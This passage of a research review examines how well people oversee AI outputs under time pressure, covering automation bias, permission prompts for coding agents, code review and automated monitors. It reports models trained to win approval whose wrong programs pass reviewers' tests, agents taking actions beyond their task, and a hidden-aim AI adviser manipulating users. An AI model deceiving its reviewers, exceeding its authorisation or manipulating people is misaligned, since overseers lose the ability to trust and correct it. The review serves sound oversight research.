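An expert who first said 20%, then saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30%, would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. However, the measure doesn't account for direction. An expert who went from 20% to 10% after seeing the same AI estimate would score 0.25 despite moving away from it, so erratic guesses made in a hurry could be counted as reliance. In a separate analysis that accounts for direction, experts also gave the AI estimate more weight with the time limit (0.48) than without it (0.41).

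This extra reliance did little harm overall. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points at their own pace and 15.3 in a hurry. With AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2. More experienced staff relied on the AI estimate less, and people who felt more confident in their assisted judgements tended to rely on it more.

### Whether the advice comes first

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which having more time had opposite effects on how much AI advice influenced people. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those who had more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide for themselves before seeing a recommendation, and those who then had more time were more likely to give up their own decision and accept the recommendation.

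These results are consistent with each other if time pressure keeps people close to whichever answer came first, their own or the machine's, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A deadline should then increase automation bias when people read the machine's answer before forming their own, and reduce the influence of its advice, good or bad, when they have already made up their minds. Most of the results from Swaroop and colleagues fit this explanation, since time pressure had the largest effect on people who saw the advice first. They also found a small increase when the advice came second, but those people had less time to form their first answer as well as to revise it, so they may have trusted that answer less.

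Mastrianni and colleagues tested how people who are used to working fast respond to AI advice that arrives shortly before a deadline. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems listened to reports about injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They could decide during the report, which lasted about a minute and a half, or in the 30 seconds after it. In half of the cases, AI recommendations appeared when the report ended, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

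Many clinicians had decided before the system's recommendation appeared, so it misled few of them but also corrected few of their mistakes. Of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, clinicians had submitted 31 before it appeared. After seeing it, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two decisions and gave a wrong first answer in six more. When the recommendation was correct, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times but kept a wrong answer 51 times.

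Even so, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the AI display and recommendations as without any AI support. The recommendations may not account for all of this improvement. Clinicians were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which would be odd if following it was what helped. The answers they settled on while the report was still playing, before seeing a recommendation, were also right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when they had the same display but would get no recommendations. Some of the benefit may therefore be due to chance or easier cases. One doctor suggested that a surprising recommendation was useful even when wrong because it made the doctor stop and think.

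These findings suggest that the reviewer of the liver argument should form a view from the patient's test results before reading the case for treatment. She has barely enough time to do both in thirty seconds. If she reads the argument first, its diagnosis becomes her starting point, and the deadline leaves her little time to reconsider it.

### What people do with extra time

The order of advice can't explain all of these results. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study had about 20 minutes, yet they moved closer to GPT-4's wrong answers. They may have used the time differently from people solving puzzles. In the alien task, every rule was on the screen, so anyone with another half-minute could work out the right medicine. The freelancers had no such procedure for questions about surgery or contract law. They could look up the separate claims in GPT-4's answer, but many of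 those would be true even if the conclusion was wrong.

A reviewer with ten minutes could make the same mistake with the liver argument. They could confirm every fact in it, trusting it more with each one, without asking what else raises the enzyme.

Even an independent check can fail if training has taught the model to pass that kind of check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. They still accepted more of the wrong programs, because their tests resembled the simple ones that the model had been rewarded for passing.

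More effort did not help in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) either. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI system that gave correct advice on 28 of the 40 pictures. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to keep it. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each picture than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it followed more of the wrong advice.

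In Johnson's study, people in the low-stakes group were more likely to stand by a correct diagnosis against wrong advice when they took longer, but in the high-stakes group this link fell to almost zero. Johnson concludes that people facing high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. That is stronger than the study's estimates support, because the link did not reverse. People also chose how long to take, so the slow decisions may just have been the difficult ones.

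None of these experiments randomly assigned both how much time people had and how they used it. An experiment could give some people ten extra minutes to work on the problem without seeing the AI's answer, and others ten extra minutes to study the AI's argument. If this explanation is right, only the first group should catch many more errors.

### Reviewing AI code and agents' actions

Programmers now have to review large amounts of AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of reduced attention in public AI research projects on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the figures were weighted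 by contributor. For accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of changes, the rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time. These figures suggest that reviewers are looking less closely, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers missed.

This is consistent with programmers' own accounts. In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they said that how closely they monitored an AI agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

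Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time. A reviewer with limited time could easily spend it on the minor problems the assistant lists.

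Another approach is to ask people for fewer decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares users who approve each of an agent's actions, users who see only the actions that a second model refers to them, and users who write rules in advance. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the agent's task. The second model allowed 8 actions without asking users and referred the other 10, including all seven that went beyond the task, so its users had fewer prompts to read and more reason to be suspicious of each.

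*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people reviewing AI-written code as research still needed. For now, the clearest figures on how often people accept wrong AI code under a time limit come from Wen's study, in which ten students had ten minutes to check each short program. A reviewer approving an agent's changes to a large project may have less time and far more code to read.

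## What the evidence predicts for fast approval of AI outputs

Many people now do fast oversight at work, which means approving or rejecting each of an AI system's outputs within seconds or a few minutes. Programmers do a lot of it. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, often needs a person's permission before a risky step. Someone may also have to approve the finished work before it is added to the shared code.

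### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users are more critical of the plans the agent submits for approval, rejecting 39%.

An experiment by Anthropic is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 13.6% rejected the command. If they approved ordinary prompts as often as users do, their d′ was about 0.8 and their acceptance threshold about −1.5, which would make them about as good as Cal at telling good from bad, but much readier to accept. These estimates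 are rough because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected. The company was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than with their own files.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. They approved 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The 40% includes approvals of a phone call to an airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people, 30 approved that call, and many users might welcome it.

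Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The request looks fine, but the agent has already copied the raw invoice data into that file.

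In one experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the bad requests and 92% of the good ones. Another group saw the original instructions, the file's history and a sentence describing the combined effect. They took 33 seconds and approved 24% of the bad requests and 86% of the good ones. This group was better at telling bad requests from good ones (d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.3) and less willing to approve requests overall. Most of the benefit came from having the facts, since a plain chronological list of the same events reduced approval of bad requests to 32.5%. The difference between that and 24% could be due to chance.

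### Code changes

Reviewers usually have longer to check code, but records rarely show how much of it they read. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined his own startup, which has two other engineers. In two weeks of October 2026, each of the 263 changes to the main version of the code was approved by an account other than its author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, and nobody had recorded whether he or the agent made the decision.

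One afternoon, an engineer at the company approved eight connected changes, totaling 1,325 altered lines, within ten minutes, each with a written review. The engineer may have read the code earlier. One engineer told Manji that AI agents read the changes and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks what the agents found.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that developers had accepted 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for an agent called Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. These times include waiting, so they are a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. In a different sample, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that developers accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted changes and 91.0% of human ones. The lower rate for agent-assisted changes doesn't suggest that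 developers approve agents' code without scrutiny.

However, individual reviewers may become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Their approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got into the habit of approving, but they did not measure code quality, so improvements in the agents' code could also explain the rise.

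Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more reassuring trend. Among agent-written changes that projects accepted, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if people now review more changes but review each one less thoroughly. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some trends reverse depending on whether the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

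### An example with 1,000 outputs

These records don't show how many bad changes got through, because nobody knows which ones were bad. Signal detection theory can give a rough estimate. Suppose Ann, whose d′ is 1.10, reviews 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of them bad. Her manager lets her wrongly reject only 2% of the good ones, since every rejection delays somebody's work.

To accept 98% of good outputs, she needs a z(H) of 2.05. Her z(F) is then 2.05 − 1.10 = 0.95, so she accepts 83% of the bad outputs, about 17 of the 20. If haste lowers her d′ to 0.80, z(F) rises to 1.25 and she accepts about 18. The table compares this with looser limits on rejection.

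| Good outputs wrongly rejected | Bad outputs accepted, d′ = 1.10 | Bad outputs accepted, d′ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (20 of 980) | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 5% (49 of 980) | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 20% (196 of 980) | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The bottom row shows Ann's usual threshold. The pressure not to reject good work makes her accept about nine more bad outputs, even when she has plenty of time. Rushing adds only about two without that pressure, and about one once the 2% limit applies. Giving Ann more time but keeping the limit would therefore help very little.

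Removing the limit is expensive too, because Ann would then reject 196 good outputs instead of 20. The best threshold depends on the base rate, b, and on the costs of the two errors:

best c = ln[(b × cost of false acceptance) / ((1 − b) × cost of false rejection)] / d′

If 2% of outputs are bad and d′ is 1.10, the 2% limit is right when accepting a bad output does about nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Ann's usual threshold is right when it does about 35 times as much harm. If both errors are equally harmful, she should approve almost everything. A 97% approval rate can therefore be sensible for commands that are easy to undo, but would be hard to defend for treatment decisions.

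Like the formulas for d′ and c, these figures assume that impressions of good and bad outputs are equally spread out. If impressions of bad outputs were one and a half times as spread out, Ann would accept about 15 bad outputs under the 2% limit instead of 17, because more of them would look obviously wrong. The example also treats each judgement as independent. In practice, one AI system may repeat an error in many outputs, and a reviewer who misses it once may miss it every time. The average would stay the same, but some batches would be much worse than others. The drop in d′ is about the size found with headlines and syllogisms, but nobody has measured it for a job like Ann's.

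### Rare errors and long sessions

The example assumes that Ann's rate of wrongful rejection stays fixed, but reviewers may also become more lenient simply because they seldom see a bad output. The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 visual search study in which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group suggested that when tools were rare, people mainly became less willing to report one, while remaining about as good at telling whether one was there.

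The two experiments on permission prompts show a similar difference. In one, testers caught 14% of dangerous commands when there was one per session. In the other, people caught 60% of bad actions when more than a third of all actions were bad. But the experiments also used different tasks and instructions.

A comparison within the second experiment doesn't support the idea that people become stricter when more of the actions they review are bad. People who saw only the ten actions referred by a second model, seven of them bad, approved 46% of the bad actions, compared with 40% for people who saw everything. The difference may be chance, and ten actions may be too few for anyone to notice how common bad actions were.

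Detection can also get worse over a long session. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more of them after the first half-hour, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been tired or just used to approving. The testers who saw the most prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster.

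A reviewer's job differs from these tasks in important ways. A searcher who looks straight at a hammer will usually recognise it, but a reviewer can read every word of the liver argument and still miss the flaw. Making bad arguments more common might make the reviewer more suspicious without helping her find the flaw. However, a reviewer can reread a paragraph or take a break, while Mackworth's observers could not go back to a jump they had missed.

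### Which predictions researchers have tested

The table applies the findings to people who approve AI outputs quickly. "Tested" means an experiment varied the relevant condition and measured errors in judging AI outputs or advice. "Partly tested" means the evidence is indirect or has an obvious alternative explanation. "Inferred" means the prediction is based on calculation or research about other tasks.

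| Prediction | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to win approval produce wrong outputs that people accept more often | Tested | Wen and colleagues, with small models |
| People in a hurry follow more bad advice if they see it before forming their own view | Tested | Swaroop and colleagues, in one puzzle task |
| Reviewers catch fewer bad outputs late in a long session | Partly tested | Anthropic's planted commands |
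| Reviewers catch more bad actions if the prompt shows how earlier steps bear on them | Partly tested | Hossain and colleagues, in a small study |
| Reviewers catch a smaller share of bad outputs when these are rare | Inferred | Visual search |
| A tight limit on wrongful rejections lets through more bad outputs than haste does | Inferred | The example above |

An experiment could test the last two predictions together by giving people the same AI outputs while varying the share of bad ones, the time limit and the penalty for rejecting good work.

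### Judging first and checking one thing

The main evidence for asking people to think before they see an AI system's answer comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. They made some people give their own answer first, made others wait for the AI's answer, and let others see it only on request. People relied less on wrong advice under these designs than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy thinking hard.

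A reviewer with eight seconds can't redo an agent's work, but could look at the proposed action before reading the agent's case for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve something harmful. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the check less accurate. Whether human reviewers would also do better without the explanation is untested.

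Checking one diagnostic feature is quick if someone knows which one to check. Engineers at Manji's company said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic run had passed. But checking the wrong feature gives false confidence. A script at the company checked an overall status instead of the required test and recorded four changes as having passed when they had not.

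### AI-written warnings and automated checks

AI systems can also criticise outputs for a human reviewer. After Anthropic introduced automated reviews of its own code, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% (InfoQ, 2026). A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. These figures don't measure how many errors the reviews caught, and engineers may not have checked every finding.

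*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI warnings with 120 people. They discussed decisions, such as whom to hire, with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden aim. For half of the participants, a second, weaker model read the conversation and privately warned them about possible manipulation. The deceptive adviser achieved its hidden aim 65.4% of the time without these warnings and 30.4% with them. The warnings also lowered the success rate of honest advisers by 8.6 percentage points.

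That trade-off is worthwhile if deceptive advice is common. But if only 20 of 1,000 pieces of advice were deceptive and the effects stayed the same, the warnings would prevent about 7 bad decisions and turn about 84 good decisions into bad ones. Some of those 84 might do little harm. In one scenario, people who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually offered the specific files instead.

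An automated check can also replace the human reviewer. Anthropic reports that its check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In a batch like Ann's, it would block about 4 good outputs and accept about 3 bad ones, compared with 20 and 17 for Ann. But 52 cases is a small sample, and noticing that a command deletes files is easier than noticing that an argument for a treatment is unsound. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The company advises against using the check in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

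Letting users write rules in advance was less successful. In the experiment with 18 actions, people could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose to be asked in 81% of cases, then approved 67% of the bad actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer bad actions than people who had no rules and were asked about every action.

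### Planted errors and a slower second look

An organisation could mix known errors into the queue and tell reviewers at once when they miss one. In a 2007 study by Wolfe's group, short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again. Anthropic's experiment shows that errors can be planted safely, since testers saw a dangerous command but nothing dangerous ran. But the company used the planted commands only to measure performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback would have helped. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and people may learn to recognise only the planted kind.

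No study has directly tested slower review of a sample either, but the example shows roughly how long it would take. At thirty seconds each, Ann needs about eight hours to review 1,000 outputs. Under the 2% limit, she accepts about 977 of them, including 17 bad ones. A colleague who spent ten minutes on each of 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs would need another eight hours. The sample would contain fewer than one bad output on average, and about four times in ten it would contain none. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare errors, though over many batches it would show how often they get through.

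Ann could instead send the outputs she doubts most to the colleague. At her usual threshold, she would send 196 good outputs and 12 of the 20 bad ones. The good outputs she wrongly doubted would then get a second look instead of being rejected, which removes much of the pressure to approve. But ten minutes for each output would take about 35 hours, and she would still approve the other 8 bad ones. The benefit also depends on whether the colleague can recognise the 12 as bad, which more time alone doesn't guarantee.

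### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article does not set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. Ann could have full authority to reject outputs, understand automation bias, and still accept 17 of the 20 bad ones.

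These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. An AI system that recommended treatments to the hospital's reviewers would probably fall into the later group. Most coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover their permission prompts.
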